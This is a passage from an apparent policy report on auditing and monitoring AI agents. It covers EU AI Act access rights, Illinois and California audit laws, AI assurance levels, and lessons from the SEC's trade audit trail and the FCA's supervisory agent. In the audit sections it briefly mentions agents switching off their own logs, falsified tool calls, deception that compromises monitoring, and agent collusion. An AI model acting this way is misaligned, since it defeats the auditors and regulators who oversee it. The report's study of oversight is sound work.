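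Getting Birch's records is harder. Its agent isn't intended for recruitment, so it may not be high-risk on its own, in which case Birch has no duty to log anything. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. Such an agreement could oblige Birch to keep its logs and share them. But if Alder's agent found Birch's in a public directory and called it automatically, there may be no agreement. The duty also doesn't apply to tools that a supplier offers the public under an open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models.

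The platform operator might have the best record, since the message went through its system. But the Act's rules apply to "operators" in a narrower sense that includes providers, deployers and distributors. A platform that sells agents could count as a distributor, while one that only carries their messages might not. The authority might then have no clear right under the Act to the one record that links the two agents.

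If the logs are gone, the equality body can ask for a test. The authority could give Alder's agent 300 pairs of applications, identical except that one in each pair includes a two-year career break. If the agent rejected 150 of the applications with a break and 90 of those without, that would be strong evidence that it treats career breaks unfavourably. To find out why, the authority could repeat the test with Birch's warning deleted from each summary. If rejections of applications with a break fell to 90, the warning caused the extra rejections, although Alder would still have to explain why its agent relied on it.

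The test must include Birch's agent, because Alder's agent might pass on its own. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two models together wrote vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% separately. The experiment tested deliberate misuse, so it doesn't show how often ordinary combinations go wrong, only that testing agents separately may not be enough. If either company has updated its agent since March, the test result won't prove what happened to this applicant.

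The equality body might have learned of the problem without a complaint. The Act counts a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident, which the provider of a high-risk system must report to the market surveillance authority. The authority must then inform the rights bodies. But Nugteren points out that each provider reports only what it can see in its own logs. Birch sees an accurate summary and Alder sees a lower ranking after a warning, so both may fail to recognise an incident.

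If Alder had also developed the model, the AI Office would supervise Alder and a national authority would supervise the supermarket, so the equality body would presumably need to ask both. Alder could also object that, under one rule, information collected through the AI Office's new powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, while the equality body wants to enforce discrimination law. That objection should probably fail because Article 77 exists to help such bodies do their work, but the text doesn't explicitly resolve the conflict.

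### Which powers already apply

If the supermarket had rejected the applicant in November 2026, the equality body would have had far fewer records to request, because authorities' rights of access took effect before the duty to create most of those records.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers; confidentiality |
| 2 August 2026 | Access under Articles 74, 77, 91 and 92; fines for model developers |
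| 2 December 2027 | Logging and other duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. An equality body can request documents, but until December 2027 the Act doesn't require a company that makes hiring agents to write them. Until then, the body has to rely on national equality law, data protection law and whatever documents the company happens to have.

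Some agents may escape the duties even after that. Under Article 111, the rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. The European Parliament and Council explain that if one unit was on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model can share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could in principle keep using an unchanged hiring agent from 2027 indefinitely without the required logs. But providers update agents often, and replacing the underlying model should count as a significant change, though the Act doesn't explicitly settle this.

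The Commission's powers over models are more useful now, because the developers' duties already apply. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but few of the models behind current agents are that old. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or information. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests, so outsiders may not learn of one unless the Commission or the company announces it.

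Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how outside experts take part. Judging by the July investigation, these rules should entitle the experts to enough computing capacity and to models whose safety filters don't block their work.

Logging standards could remove some of the uncertainty about what a high-risk system must record. Two relevant standards were still in draft in spring 2026, according to Help Net Security: prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. For a shared platform, the most useful addition would be a case number that passes from one agent to the next and appears in every company's log. Without one, the equality body could obtain complete logs from both Alder and Birch but be unable to tell which warning concerned the woman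 who complained.

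## Who may audit: state laws and assurance levels in the United States

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. American states have turned to private auditors instead, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may do this work. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. California will regulate the auditors, but neither of its two laws requires a company to hire one. Six technology companies have also promised independent assessments in a voluntary accord with the White House.

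| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Audits from 2028 | Compulsory registration from 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 | September 2026 |
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody | The signatories, voluntarily |
| Who qualifies as auditor | A firm with demonstrated competence | Anyone who registers and follows the rules of conduct | Organisations the state designates as expert | Not defined |
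| Independence | No financial interest either way; fee can't depend on the result | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work | No control by the company; fee can't depend on the result | Not defined |
| Guaranteed access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | None | None | Not specified |
| Who receives the report | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | The audited company | No rule for audit reports | A committee of the company's board |
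| What the public sees | A summary and the redacted report | The auditor's registration details | The criteria for designation | No publication promised |

### Illinois: a compulsory annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. California and New York have similar laws on frameworks and incident reports, and DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the prominent difference.

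The audit concerns catastrophic risks, so it covers little of what agents do to ordinary people. It does not cover a hiring agent that rejects women, for example. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack by unsupervised agents could reach that threshold, so a framework should address agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

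The Act doesn't require the auditor to hold a licence. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by working with specialists. The developer picks and pays the auditor, and the Act sets no waiting period for people who move between the two. The report must name the members of the audit team and disclose their conflicts of interest, but the Act doesn't explicitly exclude people with conflicts.

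The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes or copies. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation, assesses the developer's internal controls, and describes the audit methods and the kind of information reviewed.

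The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act gives them no explicit right to the full report, but it exempts any full copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected they might obtain one. Without the full report, Illinois officials may be unable to check whether a redaction was necessary. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires platforms to send the authorities the complete audit report.

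### California: registered auditors and designated verifiers

California enacted both of its laws on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's work inside Anthropic probably isn't covered, because METR assesses risks, not legal compliance.

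Registration mainly requires an auditor to disclose its certifications, the laws it audits against and its operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a warning that registration isn't an endorsement. Auditors don't have to pass an exam, but once registered they must assemble a team with the necessary skills. Nobody may audit matters for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months, or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

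An earlier version would also have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, and that prospect may influence her even if nobody mentions it.

AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access, but she must report any material gaps in what the company let her see. The report goes to the company, which has no duty under this law to publish it. The auditor must also keep the evidence for her results for ten years. This could conflict with the rules in Illinois, where a developer can forbid her to keep copies, so a firm that audits the same controls for both states should resolve this before it starts.

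The second law creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop, by January 2028, criteria that cover an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a lapse in cybersecurity. Designated organisations report each year to the agency and the Legislature. These reports cover their own methods and funding, not the companies they have assessed.

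Companies have a modest incentive to use such an auditor, because an audit under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. Lawmakers were right to drop this presumption, because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

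### The White House accord and federal law

The accord of 29 September 2026 took effect before any of these audit rules. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

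According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. In one respect this is a better test than Illinois's check on whether a company follows its framework, since a company could follow its framework fully and still have monitors that miss dangerous behaviour. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and the accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

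Illinois will let a developer comply with federal rules instead of undergoing the state's audit, but only if those rules are at least as strict on incident reporting and require equivalent independent audits. Compliance with the proposed FRONTIER Act would therefore count in Illinois only if Congress included such audits in the act. The accord wouldn't qualify because its four commitments don't include reporting incidents to the government.

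### Four levels of assurance

None of these texts defines how deep an audit must go before outsiders can rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box from white-box access to the AI system. The AALs also grade how long auditors stay, what they can learn about the company and how independent they are.

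| Level | Access required | What the auditor can conclude | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; several versions of a model through an API, with chains of thought and the option to switch off safety filters; company statements and some interviews | No glaring problems in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
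| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; interviews across departments | The company did what it claims in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
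| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

The most important step is from AAL-1, where the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, to AAL-2, where she bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. For example, she repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

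The scale rests on the idea of an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part she examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- **The auditor examines the wrong system.** A company's public product may be well controlled while an internal model is not.
- **The system changes after the audit.** If a travel agent gains access to a new payment tool in May, an audit from March may no longer apply.
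- **Safe parts combine badly.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still cause harm when it runs as an agent and chains many tool calls together.
- **Security is strong in the wrong place.** A company may protect its public API well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves.

Annual audits are especially prone to the second error. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and to lapse when those conditions change. An Illinois developer could release a new model a month after its audit and keep the old report on its website for most of a year.

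The scale is based on practice in other industries, not on a comparison of AI audits at different levels, so the boundaries between levels are partly guesswork. But the July investigation, in which investigators found the falsified tool calls on their third visit, supports the idea that deeper access changes what auditors find. The scale also grades audits of a single AI developer, so even an AAL-4 audit of Anthropic might show little about how its customers' agents treat one another on another company's platform.

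### The level each law would support

An Illinois auditor's rights depend on what "materials" means and on what the developer has promised. If the developer promises in its framework to monitor every agent it runs internally, the auditor has to judge whether it kept that promise. She can't do that without the list of agents and the monitoring logs, so she can reasonably demand them. This kind of evidence belongs to AAL-2.

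The auditor may also want to know whether the monitor would catch an agent that switched off its own logs. She would have to run a test to find out, but the Act doesn't mention testing, access to models or staff interviews. She could argue that a model is "material" too, or that she can't assess the developer's controls without talking to the people who operate them. The developer could reply that the Act entitles her only to documents. If the developer refused her access, she could describe the limits of her evidence in the report, but the Act sets out no procedure for resolving the dispute.

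On the narrow reading, she has a strong right to read but no right to test, so the statute doesn't guarantee even AAL-1. She would know more than an AAL-1 auditor about the company's decisions but less about its models. On the generous reading, she might gather much of the evidence for AAL-2. Even then, the developer partly determines the depth of its own audit, because it writes the framework. A vague framework would reduce what she could demand, since verifying a promise to "monitor agents appropriately" requires far fewer records than verifying a promise to monitor all of them.

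An auditor working under Illinois's terms could not reach AAL-3, because that level requires authority to examine any area of the company, payment from a source other than the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted report, none of which the Act guarantees.

The California laws and the accord guarantee no particular access, so an auditor could reach any assurance level or none, depending on her contract. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR already has deeper access than any of the statutes guarantees. California does require auditors to disclose gaps. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Under that rule, a developer that refused the test of its monitor could not expect a clean report.

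### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that someone must also check the auditors. Illinois and California prohibit fees that depend on a favourable result (Illinois General Assembly), but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if she writes a harsh report.

 California's explicit ban covers designated verification organisations, not every registered auditor. In other industries, letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems.

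One proposal would create a non-profit body for AI auditing, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would write auditing standards that the government must approve, inspect the quality of audits, and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. Keeping it outside the government could let it hire specialists and revise its standards quickly.

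An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead gives an existing agency the narrower task of deciding which organisations are expert enough.

Under AB 1405, the agency can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint and remove it from the registry. But the audited company may be the only party outside the auditor with a copy of the report, and it has little reason to complain that the audit was too lenient. The auditor's employees could report a lenient audit, and the law protects them if they do. Routine inspections of a sample of audits would be more reliable than waiting for an employee to come forward.

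### Cost and scarce expertise

Business groups objected to California's registry from the start. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records the Business Software Alliance's concern that audits are costly and the industry is still developing. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature, arguing that a registry without objective standards would produce audits of uneven quality and create distrust.

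An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, so cost is a weak objection to the Illinois audit. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though concern for its reputation may matter more.

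The cost is more serious for auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the registry. If 50 auditors covered that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could exclude small non-profits. Computing is a further cost. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplied the $400,000 in credits for the July investigation, a sum within the estimated price of an entire AAL-1 audit. The Illinois Act doesn't require developers to provide computing capacity.

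The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. Recent employees could handle narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. These compromises seem reasonable while the field is small, as long as the audit report discloses them.

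MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Standards may not be ready by then either. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. The Chamber's objection therefore applies at least as much to the Illinois audit as to California's registry.

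Delaying the audits would remove much of the pressure to develop those standards, so it would be better to start with modest audits. Illinois could also require every report to state its assurance level, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Readers could then tell whether the auditor had tested the developer's models or only read its documents.

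## Market surveillance: the US Consolidated Audit Trail and the FCA's monitoring agent

Stock market regulators receive records of orders every trading day, without opening an investigation or negotiating access, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law will examine a developer once a year. Their experience applies to shared agent platforms because automated traders working for many owners already trade on the same exchanges and react to one another within milliseconds. In the United States, regulators track these traders through the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and listed options. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, wants an AI agent to do part of the monitoring.

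### Why the SEC ordered a single audit trail

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Prices soon recovered most of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator took until the end of September to publish a full explanation of this "flash crash". The SEC concluded that its existing data systems were "outdated and inadequate", according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees brokers, to build one audit trail for the whole market.

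Regulators already had plenty of data, but it was scattered across separate sources. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older ones. For decades, brokers filled in questionnaires on blue paper, and since the late 1980s they have answered the same kind of request electronically, in what the industry still calls "blue sheets". Nasdaq shares had their own audit trail, and so did options. To follow one trader across markets, an investigator had to convert these records to a common format and match them. Matching sometimes failed because two sources had no identifying field in common.

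The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024, 14 years after the flash crash, that the system was fully in place. Regulators could still use it to explain only part of a similar crash. The official account traced the flash crash partly to a very large sale of stock index futures, which the CAT doesn't cover because a different regulator oversees them. Agents that work across several platforms would create the same gap if each platform had its own audit trail.

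### Following one order

Suppose Dana, a customer of a broker called Harbor, orders 500 shares. The table shows a simplified version of the records, with invented times and numbers.

| Time | Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:03.120 | Harbor receives the order | Harbor | Order number H204; Dana's customer code, C71 |
| 10:15:03.126 | Harbor sends the order to an exchange | Harbor | H204; routing number R88 |
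| 10:15:03.128 | The exchange accepts the order | The exchange | R88; the exchange's own order number, X519 |
| 10:15:03.131 | The exchange matches it with a sell order | The exchange | X519; the sell order's number |

Each of the four records shares a number with the next, though no number appears in all four. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, joins the records in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the chain a single identifier, so a regulator can start from any record and find the others. If Harbor passed the order to a second broker first, the chain would have more links. Harbor and the exchange also report the hand-off separately, so if one of them left it out or changed it, their reports wouldn't match.

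Dana has the same customer code at every broker she uses, so a regulator can see that one person bought through Harbor and sold through another firm, without knowing who she is. Harbor sends her tax number to the CAT only in scrambled form, and the system generates her code from that.

Synchronised clocks help investigators put different people's orders in sequence. In front-running, for example, a trader who knows that a client is about to place a large order buys first, and an investigator has to show which order came earlier. The CAT plan requires brokers to keep the clocks on their electronic systems within 50 milliseconds of NIST's. One broker's clock could be 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, so if their orders appear 60 milliseconds apart, the timestamps can't prove which came first. The chain of identifiers still shows the sequence of events within a single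 order.

The CAT collects data continuously but not in real time. Brokers have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, so a regulator could use the data to reconstruct a crash but not to stop one. Exchanges halt trading through separate mechanisms. Some records arrive after the deadline, and the operator has to rebuild the affected chains. In March 2026 the SEC rejected a proposal to stop rebuilding them for records more than four days late. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* reports that the SEC didn't consider a saving of $1.5 million to $2 million worth the risk to data quality.

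### Scale and cost

The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day. By 2024, the CAT was taking in 154 trillion a year, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the planned number. Much of the growth probably came from automated traders revising their prices for options. The SEC calculates that the number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

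The SEC had expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges initially approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025 but only about $156 million for 2026, after the SEC relaxed some requirements. One of these requirements concerned how completely the operator must link orders by the next day, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*.

The 2026 budget comes to about one dollar per million records at 2024 volumes. The cost per record is low because each record is short and has a fixed structure. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack often ran to millions of tokens each, so storing and searching agents' full traces would cost far more per record.

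### Who can search the data

Under the 2016 plan, only regulatory staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may access the data, and only for surveillance and other regulatory work. The expected number of users was about 3,000, though the current number may differ. Because exchanges compete and one could profit from knowing how orders reach another, the plan requires each exchange to keep its regulatory staff's access separate from its commercial side.

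The plan uses role-based access control and least privilege, down to individual fields in a record. As originally designed, the two main kinds of access worked like this:

- **Trading data.** Authorised staff could search orders and trades, but the results showed customers only as codes.
- **Customer identity.** Names and other personal details sat in a separate database. Permission to search trades did not include access to it, and a senior officer at each exchange had to confirm at least once a year that the people with access still needed it.

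The plan also requires the search tool to log each query, including the search terms, who submitted it, and the times it was submitted and the results arrived. For identity data, the operator had to keep a full record of who looked at what, and its heads of compliance and security had access to a daily report. A firm using Microsoft's Purview would want the same kind of record of an auditor's searches.

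### The removal of names

The SEC has since removed the identity data in three steps, which its concept release sets out:

1. In March 2020, it allowed the exchanges to stop collecting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers.
2. On 10 February 2025, it added an exemption for the names, addresses and years of birth of individual Americans.
3. On 13 January 2026, it made these exemptions a permanent part of the plan and extended them to foreign customers, companies and authorised traders. It also enabled the exchanges to delete the customer details already in the database.

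The main argument for the change was security. A database that connects millions of investors' names to their trades would attract thieves and foreign governments, and the SEC had disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its own system for company filings. Another objection, on principle, was that nearly all the people in the database have done nothing to justify an investigation. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that industry groups described the threat to investors' privacy as "Orwellian".

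Cost was a weaker reason for removing names, addresses and birth dates. The saving is $7 million to $9 million a year, according to a 2025 SEC notice, or roughly 5% of the 2026 budget.

The case for keeping names is that some investigations start with a person or group, and codes are of little use for these. Suppose five accounts at five brokers buy options the day before a takeover. The shared customer code would show if one person owned all five, but if they belong to five relatives, there are five codes and nothing in the CAT connects them. An investigator with addresses might have noticed that three of the buyers live in the same house. And if an informant names a banker's brother-in-law, the investigator can't search the CAT for him by name.

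She can still get the names by sending the brokers a blue-sheet request, but she has to wait for the answers, and the brokers learn which trades interest her. The SEC acknowledges that regulators rely more on these older sources than it expected in 2016.

The SEC was probably right to remove the names. The code still lets investigators connect one customer's trades across brokers, which is the most valuable use of identity data, and they usually need a name only after they have found something suspicious. But the arrangement depends on brokers answering requests for names quickly and on the code being hard to reverse. There are only a billion possible nine-digit tax numbers, so if the scrambling used a publicly known formula and no secret, a thief could scramble all of them and look for matches. Someone who already knows about a few of a person's trades may also be able to identify that person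 from their trading pattern.

### Who should pay, and who should be in control

Exchanges and brokers have disputed for years who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the model, and the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in 2025. The court found that the SEC had not justified shifting the cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

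The exchanges then proposed a new model that barred them from passing on their costs. FINRA (2025) called this ban unlawful and argued that the proposal did not address the court's fundamental objections. The SEC went ahead with the model in March 2026, and opponents returned to the same court within days. From May, brokers owed $1 per million shares traded, according to an SEC filing. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes whether the SEC had the authority to require the CAT at all.

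On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and run the system in place of 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would fund it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the current rules remain in force. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* adds that the rule would limit use of the data to authorised regulatory staff and extend some clock requirements to the exchanges for the first time.

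The proposal is a compromise. CNA notes that Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which SEC chairman Paul Atkins contributed, had called for abolishing the CAT. But the CAT is the only comprehensive source of its kind, and the SEC has used it in cases such as an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, also called for the SEC to take over, after years of complaints about costs and governance.

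Direct SEC control would end the argument over fees, and one agency can decide faster than 29 owners. But it would weaken the separation of duties. A FINRA subsidiary now holds the log of what SEC staff search for. If the SEC owned the database, it would also control the log of its own staff's searches. The SEC plans to hire an outside operator, so it could require that operator to keep the log where SEC staff can't edit it. It could also have its inspector general review samples of the log.

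### The FCA's monitoring agent

In June 2026, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said the regulator was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, where financial firms mostly trade with one another. The agent would work through a billion rows of data a day, alongside supervisors' judgement, to tackle market abuse faster (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*).

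Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, described a more specific plan in a speech in October. National Law Review (2026) reports that the agent will supervise about 9,000 small firms that send the FCA reports of their transactions. The aim is to free human supervisors for more complex work. Few regulators could assign a person to each of 9,000 small firms, so without the agent the FCA would probably check them only occasionally.

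The FCA's data are similar to the CAT's, though the CAT takes in about 600 times as many records a day. The FCA's *Composing the future* lists 400 million order-book messages and 53 million derivative reports a day, plus more than 8 billion transaction reports a year. An agent could look for a firm that repeatedly buys just before large price rises, or for one whose reports suddenly stop.

Some limits on the agent's role are known:

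- **Decisions.** The FCA's work programme for 2026/27 keeps human decision-making at the core of regulatory action, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*.
- **Legal powers.** Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October that the FCA's priority was to use its existing powers to the full, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports. The agent therefore doesn't come with new rights to demand information.
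- **Sensitivity.** The Mills Review, which examined how AI might change retail finance, recommended that the FCA adopt AI agents for supervision. It also warned that the FCA must set its thresholds so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking.

It is still unclear whether the agent will only suggest cases to a supervisor or also contact firms and ask them for records. This is the most important limit on the agent, and neither Rathi nor the reports of Rusu's speech explain it. The FCA hasn't given an error rate either. If the agent checked all 9,000 firms every working day and wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, supervisors would receive 45 false alarms a day, or over 11,000 a year. They might then start approving or dismissing alerts without reading them, which would make their decisions a formality.

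The agent's mistakes should at least be easier to catch than those of the AI that read the Hugging Face transcripts. If it reports that a firm bought 40,000 shares two minutes before an announcement, a supervisor can check the number and the time. A claim about why the firm bought them is harder to check. The FCA's agent also needs its own trace that its developers can't alter, so that a firm can challenge an alert and an auditor can see whether the agent treats some kinds of firm more harshly.

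Trading data won't show every problem with the agents that financial firms use. If an employee stops a bank's agent from sending a customer's savings to a fraudster, for example, there is no transaction to record. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. The FCA also plans a framework for agents in finance that covers their identity, the authority people delegate to them, and who is accountable.

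### What agent platforms could copy

| Feature of the CAT | What could carry over | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | Fixed fields for tool calls, payments, permissions and times | The text of instructions and messages |
| Linked identifiers | A chain of numbers across each hand-off between agents | Hand-offs to companies that don't report |
| Synchronised clocks | A shared time standard and a maximum error | A reliable time for actions that no software recorded |
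| Separate identity data | A code for each owner, with names held elsewhere | Protection for names that appear in messages |
| Duty to report | A condition of using the platform | A law that covers every participant |

The daisy chain may be the most useful of these. In the hiring example, Alder's and Birch's logs were hard to connect without a case number that every company recorded. Under the CAT's method, the companies wouldn't need a shared case number. Alder would number its request to Birch, and both would record the number. Birch would do the same if it called a third company. Someone with access to all the logs could then reconstruct the chain, and a request that appeared in only one company's log would be a reason to ask questions.

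Keeping owners' names separate would also help, as the exposure of Moltbook's database showed. If a platform also gave all of an owner's agents the same code, an observer could group them by owner without asking the registrar that holds the names. As with Dana's tax number, the code must not be a simple scramble of the owner's email address, because anyone with a list of addresses could reverse it.

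Identifying details are harder to remove from a conversation than from an order, which has fixed fields. Dana's order contains a share, a quantity, a price and a time, so the SEC could remove her name by deleting one field. If she asks a travel agent to book a hotel near the hospital where her son Leo is having an operation, the identifying details are part of the task. Software can remove the names, but "near the hospital" and the dates might be enough for a neighbour to recognise her. Even the CAT has had trouble with less structured communication. The SEC lists the requirements for spoken activity on exchange floors among those it has had to change.

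Fixed fields also don't capture why agents acted as they did. If ten shopping agents raised their prices within a minute of one another, structured records would clearly show the pattern, but not whether the agents had colluded or had all reacted to the same increase in a supplier's price. An investigator would need the agents' messages to tell which had happened.

The US combination of the CAT and blue sheets suggests a compromise. Platforms could send regulators the structured records every day, with codes in place of names, and keep the messages for a set period. A regulator that found a suspicious pattern would request the messages for those agents and dates, and the names only if it still needed them. Most private conversations would never leave the platform. Harms that leave no trace in the structured records, such as an agent politely giving women worse advice, would not prompt a request,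 so regulators would also need to read a random sample of messages.

Regulators would also need the legal power to require any of this. US law requires brokers and exchanges to keep records and give them to the SEC, and investors ordinarily have to use a broker to trade on an exchange. Agents in general don't have to go through a comparable intermediary, since their owners can run them on their own machines and move them to a platform that keeps fewer records. Finance is a sensible place to start because agents that trade or make payments usually have to go through a regulated firm.

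## What each observer needs: a table of permissions drawn from the cases

In the eight cases, only financial regulators receive non-public records every day without asking. Every other observer needs someone to grant access, and the terms depend mostly on who grants it.

| Who grants access | Cases | How long it lasts | Which records | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform operator or its customer | Moltbook, Agentverse, Agent 365 | As long as they choose | Public pages, or whatever the assigned role opens | Nobody for public pages; otherwise whoever assigns the role |
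| An AI company, by agreement | The Hugging Face investigation, embedded evaluators, Anthropic's filtered conversations | Days to months, sometimes with no published end | Those the two sides agree on | The company can usually redact, and sometimes must approve the report |
| The law, for one purpose at a time | The Digital Services Act, the EU AI Act, Illinois | One inquiry, one project or a yearly audit | Those the purpose requires | The authority or researcher; for audits, the audited company |
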